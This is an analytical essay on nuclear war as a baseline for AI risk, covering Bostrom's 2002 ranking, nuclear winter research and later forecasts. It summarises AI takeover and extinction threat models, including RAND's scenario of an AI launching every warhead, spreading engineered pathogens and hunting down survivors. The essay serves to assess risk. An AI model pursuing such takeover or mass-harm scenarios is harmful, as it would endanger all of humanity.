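# Nuclear holocaust in Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks as a baseline for AI risk

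## What Bostrom's 2002 paper says about nuclear war and AI

An existential risk is a danger to the whole future of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002) and surveyed the ways intelligent life on Earth could end or permanently lose its prospects. Among the causes of sudden extinction, he put nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses human intelligence. Later surveys and forecasts put AI above nuclear war, and people who warn about AI now compare it to nuclear war to convey how serious they think the danger is. The 2002 list is the obvious baseline for these rankings and comparisons, but its order depends on what Bostrom was counting.

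The peer-reviewed article appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002, when Bostrom was in the philosophy department at Yale. It began as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which focuses on molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build machines atom by atom. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom announced the draft and asked for comments. He wrote that he wanted a better view of the "threat picture" so that people could find strategies for avoiding the pitfalls, and that he had given particular attention to the destructive uses of nanotechnology. The paper's origin may help explain why the misuse of nanotechnology comes first in his ranking. He also thought the subject of human extinction was badly neglected, and complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly.

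### The definition and the four categories

Bostrom sorts risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, how badly each member would suffer. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which gives six categories. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal car crash is a personal, terminal one. His local examples are a recession in one country, which is endurable, and a genocide, which is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

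Bostrom uses "terminal" for disasters that kill their victims or cripple them irreversibly, for example through lifelong imprisonment or permanent enslavement. He similarly defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", without reference to the number of dead. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, would be an endurable risk, since humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would therefore not qualify as an existential risk unless it wiped out humanity or left it permanently unable to recover.

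Bostrom's third dimension of risk is subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief based on the best evidence currently available. He compares it to betting odds, but notes that betting on human extinction would be foolish because nobody could collect.

Bostrom then divides existential risks into four categories. In a bang, a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life. In a crunch, human life continues but humanity can never develop into "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings whose minds, bodies and lifespans have been greatly enhanced by technology. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises but realizes only an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have all but disappeared.

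These categories depend heavily on value judgments. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach the posthuman stage as a disaster in its own right, even if the only obstacle is the technical difficulty of the transition and everyone lives on in comfort. A reader who does not share that view can still compare nuclear war with AI as causes of extinction, but will find the crunch and shriek categories much less useful.

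### The ranked list

Bostrom lists eleven possible bangs. The first is the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in which someone releases bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and eat up the biosphere. Nuclear holocaust is second. He gives four reasons for including it, the simplest being that we cannot be sure anyone would survive an all-out war. The third is the shutdown of a simulation. Bostrom had argued elsewhere that we should assign significant probability to living in a computer simulation, which whoever runs it could switch off. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth. His example is a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. A genetically engineered pathogen is fifth. The remaining six, in order, are accidents with nanotechnology, "something unforeseen", physics disasters,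 natural disease, asteroid or comet impact, and runaway global warming.

Bostrom ordered the list only by his rough sense of how likely each item is to cause the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. He offered the order more as "a basis for further discussion" than as a set of firm assertions. He gave no probabilities, so readers cannot know whether he thought nuclear war was slightly more likely than superintelligence to end the species or ten times more likely.

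Bostrom commits to only one probability, which covers all four of his categories of existential disaster together. In his subjective opinion, putting it below 25% would be misguided, and the best estimate might be considerably higher. He sets no deadline for it and does not divide it by cause, so it is not an estimate of the risk from nuclear war or from AI.

### Outside the list of bangs

Bostrom lists risks from AI among the shrieks as well as the bangs. In one shriek, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals people gave it, though it does not necessarily kill everyone. In another, a human mind copied onto a computer improves itself until it dominates the world. In a third, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and imposes its own values on everyone else. In a note to the crunches, Bostrom also considers a superintelligence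 that holds humanity back indefinitely. He doubts that this would be a crunch (he writes "whimper", apparently by mistake), because a machine capable of it would normally count as a form of posthumanity itself, which would make the outcome a shriek. He dismisses the scenario of a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, which he calls common in the mass media.

Nuclear war could also be a crunch rather than a bang. Bostrom writes that some bangs would certainly kill everyone, whereas humanity might survive an all-out nuclear war. If civilization collapsed, the survivors might never rebuild it, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. A primitive society that survived but never regained present technology would be a crunch.

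In Bostrom's sense, the existential risk from AI is the probability of a bang from AI plus the probability of a shriek from AI. For nuclear war, it is the probability of a bang plus the probability of a crunch. Bostrom's ranking compares only the bangs. The probability of a shriek from AI is probably larger than that of a crunch from nuclear war, since he gave the shriek scenarios "substantial probability" but thought the probability of a crunch "much smaller than that of a bang" and told readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. Nuclear war is not one of his numbered crunches, only something that might lead to one. In 2002 Bostrom would quite possibly have ranked AI above nuclear war as an existential risk but below it as a cause of extinction. He never added up these probabilities, so the paper doesn't settle the question.

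In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced the four categories with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Permanent stagnation includes a collapse from which civilization never recovers. But he wrote that one might expect people to rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war, and that anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why they wouldn't. This also makes the case that nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction seem weaker than it did in 2002.

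### Nuclear weapons as precedent

According to Bostrom's 2002 paper, humanity had probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century apart from a comet or asteroid impact. Wars and plagues, however terrible, had not altered the long-term fate of the species. The paper counts the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, as the first man-made existential risk, because some people feared at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom includes the test because those who had to decide could not be sure, and a decision can rest only on the evidence available at the time. Bostrom added in 2013 that Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the bomb project, ordered a study of the question before the test, and that the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of a risk of human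 extinction.

Bostrom writes that a "much greater" existential risk came with the American and Soviet arsenals. He claims that all-out war had a substantial probability and that its consequences "might have been persistent enough" to be global and terminal. He hedges the claim about consequences, and the evidence in his notes is mostly about the likelihood of war. President Kennedy is said to have once put the chance of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union "between one out of three and even", a remark that Bostrom takes from Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*. Bostrom also cites an essay by the philosopher Hilary Putnam for the view of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to shape early American nuclear strategy. Von Neumann reportedly held it absolutely certain that a nuclear war would come and that everyone would die in it. Bostrom uses these second-hand remarks to show that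 well-informed people were frightened, but they don't establish that a war would have killed everyone.

Bostrom did not count a smaller nuclear exchange, for instance between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk, because it would not permanently destroy or thwart humanity's potential. It might well be terminal for the cities under attack, however. He closed the passage by calling nuclear Armageddon, along with comet and asteroid strikes, "mere preludes" to the existential risks of the twenty-first century.

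Calling nuclear war a prelude seems to conflict with its second place on the list, where it ranks as more likely than superintelligence or an engineered virus to cause extinction. Bostrom must partly mean that the nuclear risk came first in time. He can also consistently hold that the new technologies together pose a greater risk than nuclear war, even though only the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology outranks it individually. But the phrase doesn't show that he already thought AI alone was the likelier cause of extinction, since he ranked it below nuclear war.

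Bostrom applies the lessons he draws from the nuclear arms race to nanotechnology. He cites an argument that rival states with molecular manufacturing would have stronger incentives than nuclear powers had to build up their arsenals and to strike first in a crisis. Destructive nanotechnology would also be harder to regulate, since it needs neither rare radioactive isotopes nor large, easily identified factories. He points out that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it. He also uses nuclear technology as a warning about accidents, since engineers could in principle have confined it to peaceful reactors, yet the world ended up with large arsenals on hair-trigger alert. He suggests that nanotechnology may call for a coordinated global strategy even more than nuclear weapons do.

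Bostrom does not compare competition over AI to the nuclear arms race. He mentions nuclear war and machine intelligence together only in the abstract, which contrasts "well-known threats such as nuclear holocaust" with the new risks and opportunities of nanotechnology and machine intelligence, and in his ranking of bangs. In the fourth bang, a superintelligence kills people because of a design mistake, and the scenario involves no rival states, first strike or deterrence. Later writers who make the arms race comparison may have good reasons for it, but they did not get it from this paper.

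### An older habit

The philosopher Derek Parfit had already pictured human extinction as a nuclear war in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. Killing the last 1% would therefore prevent nearly all of human history. Bostrom did not cite Parfit in 2002, but he quoted this passage at length in 2013, and it closely fits his 2002 grid. The 99% war is global and endurable if the survivors rebuild, and the 100% war is what Bostrom calls a bang.

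Survey evidence supports Parfit's guess about other people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his comparison to members of the British public, with 80% of people killed instead of 99%. Of the 213 who ranked the three outcomes from best to worst as Parfit expected, only 23% judged the step from near-extinction to extinction to be the larger of the two steps. In a separate group reminded of the long-term consequences, the share was 50%. Bostrom's whole category depends on a distinction that most people do not draw unprompted.

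The nearest predecessor of the 2002 list is *The End of the World* (1996) by the philosopher John Leslie, which Bostrom cites several times and calls excellent. Ronald Bracewell's review of the book, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), lists the threats Leslie covers. Nuclear war comes first, among the risks "already well recognised". "Disasters connected with computers" come much further down, among the man-made risks that people often overlook, just after genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Leslie groups the threats by familiarity and does not rank them by probability as Bostrom does.

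Leslie did connect the two dangers. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, an article previewing the book, began his survey with nuclear war and later named full-sized computers, as opposed to nanotechnology's tiny ones, as the main threat in the near future. He wrote that computers already controlled nuclear weapons to a degree that governments kept secret, and that some AI researchers thought it might be good if machines replaced humans altogether. His first guess at the risk of extinction within five centuries was 5%. The doomsday argument, which holds that we should be reluctant to believe we live exceptionally early in human history, led him to raise it to 40%. In the book he put the chance of survival at perhaps 70%. The implied risk of 30% is close to Bostrom's floor of 25%, but Leslie counted only extinction, and Bostrom thought it a mistake to apply the doomsday argument to our actual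 situation.

Researchers still tend to name nuclear war first when they give examples of extinction risks. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how likely humanity was to go extinct this century, and gave the examples of nuclear war, an asteroid impact, advanced artificial intelligence and an engineered pandemic, in that order.

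## Whether nuclear war could cause human extinction

In his one-paragraph entry on nuclear holocaust, Bostrom asks whether an all-out nuclear war would really exterminate humankind. He doesn't claim that it would, but he gives four reasons for keeping it on the list: we can't be sure that it wouldn't, the effects on the climate are poorly known, future arms races could produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did, and a war that left survivors could still cause civilization to collapse.

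### The appeal to uncertainty

For Bostrom, nuclear war counts as an existential risk as long as nobody can rule out that it would kill everyone. This follows from his use of subjective probability, which is also why he counted the first atomic test as a risk. In 2013 he gave the example of a cave, which is unsafe if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if it turns out to be empty.

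We can't be sure that nuclear war won't cause human extinction, but the same is true of almost anything, including asteroids, which Bostrom ranked tenth. This uncertainty is a reason to put nuclear war on the list, but not to rank it second. To justify that rank, we need to multiply the chance of an all-out war by the chance that such a war would kill everyone. Kennedy's remark about the odds of war bears only on the first of these.

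How much probability can doubt alone justify? The 2013 paper suggests a way to think about it. Suppose a scientific analysis gives some disaster a tiny probability. The chance that the analysis contains a crucial flaw may be much larger, and if it does, the disaster may be fairly likely after all. Bostrom concludes that most of the risk may lie in the possibility that the analysis is wrong. In symbols:

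P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analysis puts the chance that an all-out nuclear war kills everyone at 1 in 100,000. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and a 1 in 100 chance of extinction if it is, the total chance is about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the original estimate. If both of those chances are 1 in 10, the total is about 1 in 100. Doubt about the science can easily account for most of the total, but it doesn't favour any particular number, so we have to look at how badly the science could be wrong.

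### From detonations to famine

Bostrom gave the climate one sentence in 2002, which said the effects were "not well known" and mentioned nuclear winter in brackets. Researchers have learned a great deal since, but the effects are still not well known. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by a committee of scientists at the request of the US Congress, traces the effects of a nuclear war from the choice of targets to the impact on society and sets out what is unknown at each step. It includes no new modelling, leaves out radioactive fallout, and gives no death toll. The uncertainty accumulates from step to step, so starvation, which comes last, is the least certain.

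The chain starts with the number of warheads fired. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000, and the others have 400, 150 and one. The committee assumed that a country at war would fire about half its stockpile and keep the rest to defend itself against other countries. Many earlier studies assumed arsenals of tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer exist.

The flash of a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave that follows may blow out some flames, but it also breaks up buildings and starts new fires. If enough fuel burns at once, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries smoke to great heights. How much fuel a modern city contains and how its rubble would burn are not well understood, and the wartime fires of the 1940s may be a poor guide.

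The effect on the climate depends heavily on how much fuel burns. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* simulated individual fires and then fed the soot into a climate model. With 10 kilograms of burned fuel per square metre, the soot soon left the atmosphere and had no average effect on the global climate. With sixteen times as much fuel and 100 simultaneous fires like past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth.

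Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which warm the air around them and rise further. Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose this way and lasted for months, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the worst nuclear scenarios involve 150 million tonnes.

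According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists largely agree that a large mass of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much there. Scientists at universities and civilian federal laboratories tend to expect severe cooling, while those at Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, which design American nuclear weapons, tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests shape their judgment, though he adds that the civilian scientists were not politically neutral either and that many of the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

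If the soot does rise high enough, models predict severe climate effects. Ananth Ranjithkumar and his colleagues simulated a small nuclear war at the border between Ukraine and Russia (University of Exeter, *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*). In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C on average in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. The climate disruption lasted about six years. Around 40% of the long-lived radioactive material eventually came down in the Southern Hemisphere, so distance from the war would not fully protect people.

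The highest death tolls come from models of the world's food supply after a nuclear war. In the largest war, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each strike cities in seven countries, killing about 360 million people and sending up 150 million tonnes of soot. By the end of the second year, more than five billion of the model's 6.7 billion people are without food. Three to four years after the war, the world's crops yield around 90% fewer calories. In a smaller war between India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads send up 5 million tonnes of soot, kill about 27 million people directly and leave about 255 million without food.

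These figures depend on how people behave as much as on the weather. The modellers assumed that international trade in food would stop, which raises the death toll. They also assumed that people would eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country would distribute its food to keep as many people alive as possible, which may well be too hopeful. If people everywhere shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops now fed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The war with 4,400 warheads is also more than twice the size of the National Academies' largest scenario.

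Even in the worst of these cases, about a billion people survive, so the model would have to be very wrong for the war to cause human extinction. Australia would still have enough food because its wheat does comparatively well, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, though both would probably receive large numbers of refugees.

Food models could be wrong in several ways because they leave out a lot, including damage to the ozone layer, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. In earlier simulations, a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot destroyed as much as 75% of the world's ozone. Several years after the war, the ultraviolet index passed 35 in the tropics; the World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, used such results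 to estimate deaths from skin cancer. They left out deaths from the war and the famine and assumed that people would not change their habits. A smaller war, with 5 million tonnes of soot, caused up to 75,000 extra deaths over a century. The larger one led to about 17,000 fewer, because soot blocked the sun in the first years. Skin cancer clearly would not cause human extinction. Harm to plants and animals, including crops, matters more to that question, but Xu and colleagues note that nobody has yet quantified it.

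Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied nuclear winter, writes in the abstract of CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), a talk at Stanford University, that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war "range from none to Earth's population." He thinks explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, a number approaching the population of the planet. He complains that no American federal agency has set up a research programme on the question in forty years.

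Toon is among the most pessimistic scientists, and even he writes of deaths approaching the whole population, not reaching it. The dispute over soot is mainly about whether a large war would kill hundreds of millions of people or billions. If the university scientists are right, such a war would kill a large part of humanity, but something else would have to kill the rest. The war would fall further short of extinction than the famine models suggest if the weapons laboratories are right. Bostrom's point about the climate supports a small probability of extinction, mostly from causes that nobody has modelled.

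### Larger arsenals

Bostrom was also thinking of arsenals that do not exist yet. The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. Nine countries now hold more than 12,000, according to Vermeer's 2025 account of a RAND study, so the total would have to grow nearly sixfold to return to its peak. Xu and colleagues cite a count of about 9,615 deployable warheads in June 2025, which excludes those no longer considered usable, and note that the total has levelled out over the past fifteen years.

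The world has fewer safeguards against a nuclear buildup than it once did. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, ended on 5 February 2026. Jim Haywood, a member of the University of Exeter team, called for its urgent extension. China is also expanding its arsenal quickly. The US Department of Defense estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 operational warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. This seriously changes the balance between the great powers, but 1,000 warheads is about one seventieth of the worldwide total at the Cold War peak.

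Bostrom supported his point with a figure from Leslie's *The End of the World*, which said the world had about two thousand tons of plutonium, some ten times as much as was in warheads. That total is plausible only if it includes the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, which made up most of the world's supply then and still does. To make a bomb from spent fuel, someone must first separate the plutonium chemically, which takes a large and heavily shielded plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, has in recent years put the stock of separated plutonium at roughly 550 tonnes, with about 140 tonnes of it in weapons or available for them. The stock of separated plutonium is therefore closer to four times the weapons stock than to ten.

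The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so 550 tonnes would still be enough for nearly 69,000 bombs, about as many as existed when stockpiles peaked. Bostrom's figure overstates how much plutonium is readily available, but he was right that a shortage of it would not prevent a new arms race.

In a comment on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, catastrophic risk researcher Carl Shulman agrees that the present arsenals are very unlikely to kill everyone, but thinks that estimates based on them miss much of the danger. The world economy has grown enormously since the Cold War, so if the United States and China spent the same share of their income on weapons as the superpowers did then, they could build arsenals many times larger than the old peak. They could also design warheads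 to produce more lasting fallout, and a war on that scale might involve engineered diseases and other weapons.

This seems to be the best case for taking nuclear extinction seriously, but it has clear weaknesses. A respondent in the same discussion points out that altering warheads to prolong their fallout would reduce their explosive yield and require a large change of strategy. In seventy years, no country has built such weapons, with the possible exception of a recent Russian underwater system. The respondent also questions whether old costs per warhead are a good guide, since many military systems have become far more expensive. It is hard to see why a government would want hundreds of thousands of warheads when a few hundred can already destroy an enemy's cities.

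An arsenal ten times the size would probably not make a nuclear winter ten times as severe either. The National Academies committee notes that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. Extra warheads would also increasingly fall on places with little left to burn. Fallout has no such obvious limit, so the design of warheads, which Shulman remarks on, matters more than their number.

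Nobody can rule out an arms race of this kind over the next century or two, and Bostrom's ranking isn't limited to a particular period. His argument from future arsenals is stronger than his argument from the climate, but it depends on weapons that governments might someday choose to build.

### Survivors who never rebuild

Bostrom's last reason is that a nuclear war could lead to extinction even if some people survived it. He writes that civilization might collapse, and that people reduced to a stone-age life might be no harder to wipe out than any other animal. In this scenario, the war destroys the society that people depend on, and something else kills the survivors later.

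Human history gives some reason to doubt that nuclear war would cause extinction. Bostrom observed in 2013 that humanity had survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years. For nearly all of that time, people lived without modern technology. Survivors of a nuclear war would lack their ancestors' skills and would start in a damaged environment. But they would probably be numerous and live in many different places, so a local disaster would not kill them all.

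People might also survive indefinitely but never regain modern technology, because we have used up much of the coal, oil and ore that was easiest to reach. A society starting again might need advanced machinery to extract the fuel required to build such machinery. The argument is stronger for fuel than for metals, since burned coal is gone but steel could be salvaged from ruined cities. In 2002, Bostrom considered it an open question whether a society could recover modern technology, though he acknowledged that this would be easier if plenty of information about our technology survived.

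By 2013 Bostrom had come to expect that civilization would recover from a collapse, and "unrecovered collapse" was only one form of permanent stagnation in his new classification. Another was recurrent collapse, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. He thought this would need a cause strong enough to destroy global civilization but too weak to kill everyone, and able to recur each time people rebuilt. Nuclear war seems a fairly good candidate, since any society that regained our technology could build nuclear weapons again, although the cycle would continue only if every such society collapsed in a nuclear war.

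A collapse that people survive is a crunch rather than a bang, so it does not add to the probability of extinction, which Bostrom used to rank nuclear war second. A war could also do lasting harm without causing extinction or permanent collapse. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, another essay on the same forum, thinks that people should not focus on nuclear war as a direct cause of extinction. But the commenter warns that it could wreck international cooperation, undo some of the fortunate features of modern liberal democracy and lead countries to release biological weapons.

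### An attempt to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most direct test of whether the existing warheads could exterminate humanity. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI that set out to kill every human being could do it. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, diseases and climate change. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they counted only the death of the whole species as success.

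The team judged that some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. People are too scattered for the warheads to hit them all. Explosions over the places with the most material to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's usable farmland.

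RAND's scenario is a harsher test than a real war because its hypothetical AI fires every weapon and chooses targets to kill as many people as possible. Governments at war aim at each other's forces and cities, and probably hold back about half of their weapons. If RAND's scenario would probably leave survivors, an ordinary nuclear war almost certainly would. But this result is an expert judgment, and the point about farmland depends on how many warheads exist, so it may not apply to the arsenals Shulman has in mind.

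The other two threats came closer to disproving the hypothesis. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens to kill nearly 100% of those infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves, because a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much stronger than those behind ordinary global warming could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, though ordinary warming would not cause extinction. Vermeer stresses that none of this could happen by accident, and that the AI would have to keep operating without human help.

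The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in full control could take as long as it liked to hunt down the survivors, or order some of them to kill the others. This is a reasonable criticism of RAND's general hypothesis, but it does little to support the case for nuclear extinction. Nuclear war involves no plan to kill the survivors, and once it is over, the fires go out and the soot eventually falls.

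### Nuclear war's place among the bangs

Bostrom put nuclear holocaust second on his list and a genetically engineered pathogen fifth, but the RAND team found it much easier to see how engineered diseases could kill everyone. RAND was comparing what each weapon could do, while Bostrom was estimating how likely each was to cause extinction. In 2002 thousands of warheads already existed and governments had plans for using them, so it was reasonable to think that a fairly likely war with a small chance of killing everyone was a greater danger than a disease that nobody had yet made.

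That reasoning holds only if the chance of a nuclear war causing extinction is small but not tiny. With present arsenals it now looks tiny, unless the models have missed something large. Nuclear war could still deserve second place if governments eventually build far more weapons than they have ever had, or weapons designed to poison the land. But an estimate that includes the arsenals of the distant future also has to include its AI and engineered diseases, and this raises the risk from those two much more than the risk from nuclear war.

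## How AI came to rank above nuclear war

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the causes of extinction without giving any of them a probability. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) later reported probabilities from an informal survey at an Oxford conference on such risks. Participants guessed the chance that each of several causes would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. The median answers were 30%, 10% and 1% for nuclear war, and 10%, 5% and 5% for superintelligent AI.

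By these medians, nuclear war was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but AI was five times as likely to kill everyone. The AI estimate is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, presumably because respondents thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

Bostrom's order had already changed. Nanotechnology weapons still ranked first, but now tied with AI, and respondents gave each a 5% chance of causing extinction. They gave an engineered pandemic a 2% chance, higher than nuclear war. They gave all wars combined a 4% chance, so they may have worried more about other weapons than about nuclear ones.

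Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, which could have raised the medians. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to find such catastrophes more plausible than most people do.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, the philosopher Toby Ord restated the best guesses from his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with ours. The AI figure is a hundred times the nuclear one, though he usually rounded his estimates to the nearest factor of ten.

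Ord counts human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, so his estimates cover Bostrom's 2002 categories of crunches and shrieks as well as bangs. This wider definition probably widens the gap between AI and nuclear war, since the AI total includes futures in which people live on under a machine's control. It adds little to the nuclear total. Ord knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with present arsenals to extinction, and no convincing account of how such a war could permanently end civilization.

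By 2024 he thought the nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, New START was due to lapse within two years, and the field of nuclear arms control had lost its largest donor. He saw many changes in AI risk but no clear overall direction. He gave no new estimates, saying that none of the old ones had changed much. But he had rated nuclear war so low partly because of the size of current arsenals, and he expected those arsenals to grow, perhaps substantially.

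Many people who quote a "p(doom)", their probability of disaster from AI, don't specify which outcomes they are counting. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Some people also reject ranking AI above nuclear war, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

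### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons or other large risks. Everyone answered the main questions about both AI and nuclear weapons.

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. The organisers then merged the teams. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them.

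Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they paid people on the long-range questions for predicting what the other participants would forecast. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that the people best at this tended to give lower estimates of risk. But the method is too new for anyone to know whether people who are good at predicting the group's forecasts are also right about the distant future.

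A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, which is looser than Bostrom's bang. These were the median forecasts, with nuclear experts answering for nuclear weapons and AI experts for AI:

| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: nuclear catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
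| Superforecasters: AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Superforecasters: AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Experts: nuclear catastrophe | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Experts: AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts: nuclear extinction | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Experts: AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' estimates for the period to 2100 followed the 2008 pattern. They thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The experts thought AI was the more likely cause of both.

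The order also depends on the period the forecast covers. For the period to 2030, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction, and experts thought the two were equally likely to do so. AI ranks above nuclear weapons only over longer periods, presumably because the weapons already existed and forecasters expected dangerous AI to arrive later. Bostrom's ranking, which had no time limit, is closest to the longest-range forecasts, in which AI ranks highest.

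When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, both groups of participants gave the largest share to AI. But when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk in the final survey, with AI second. Hadshar suggests they thought AI deserved less in total than nuclear risk but was underfunded at the margin.

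### The extinction share

Why does AI fall behind at one threshold and lead at the other? The chance of extinction is again a product of two chances:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction if catastrophe)

We can estimate the last term, the extinction share, by dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure. For superforecasters looking to 2100, the share is 0.074 / 4, or about 2%, for nuclear war and 0.38 / 2.13, or about 18%, for AI. The experts' figures give about 7% for nuclear war and 25% for AI. In 2008, with a billion deaths as the threshold for catastrophe, the shares were 10% for nuclear war and 100% for AI.

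The superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe was nearly ten times as likely to end in extinction. Together, these estimates made AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The 2008 figures follow almost exactly the same pattern. The experts also rated extinction from AI five times as likely, but they thought an AI catastrophe was one and a half times as likely as a nuclear one and, if it happened, nearly four times as likely to end in extinction.

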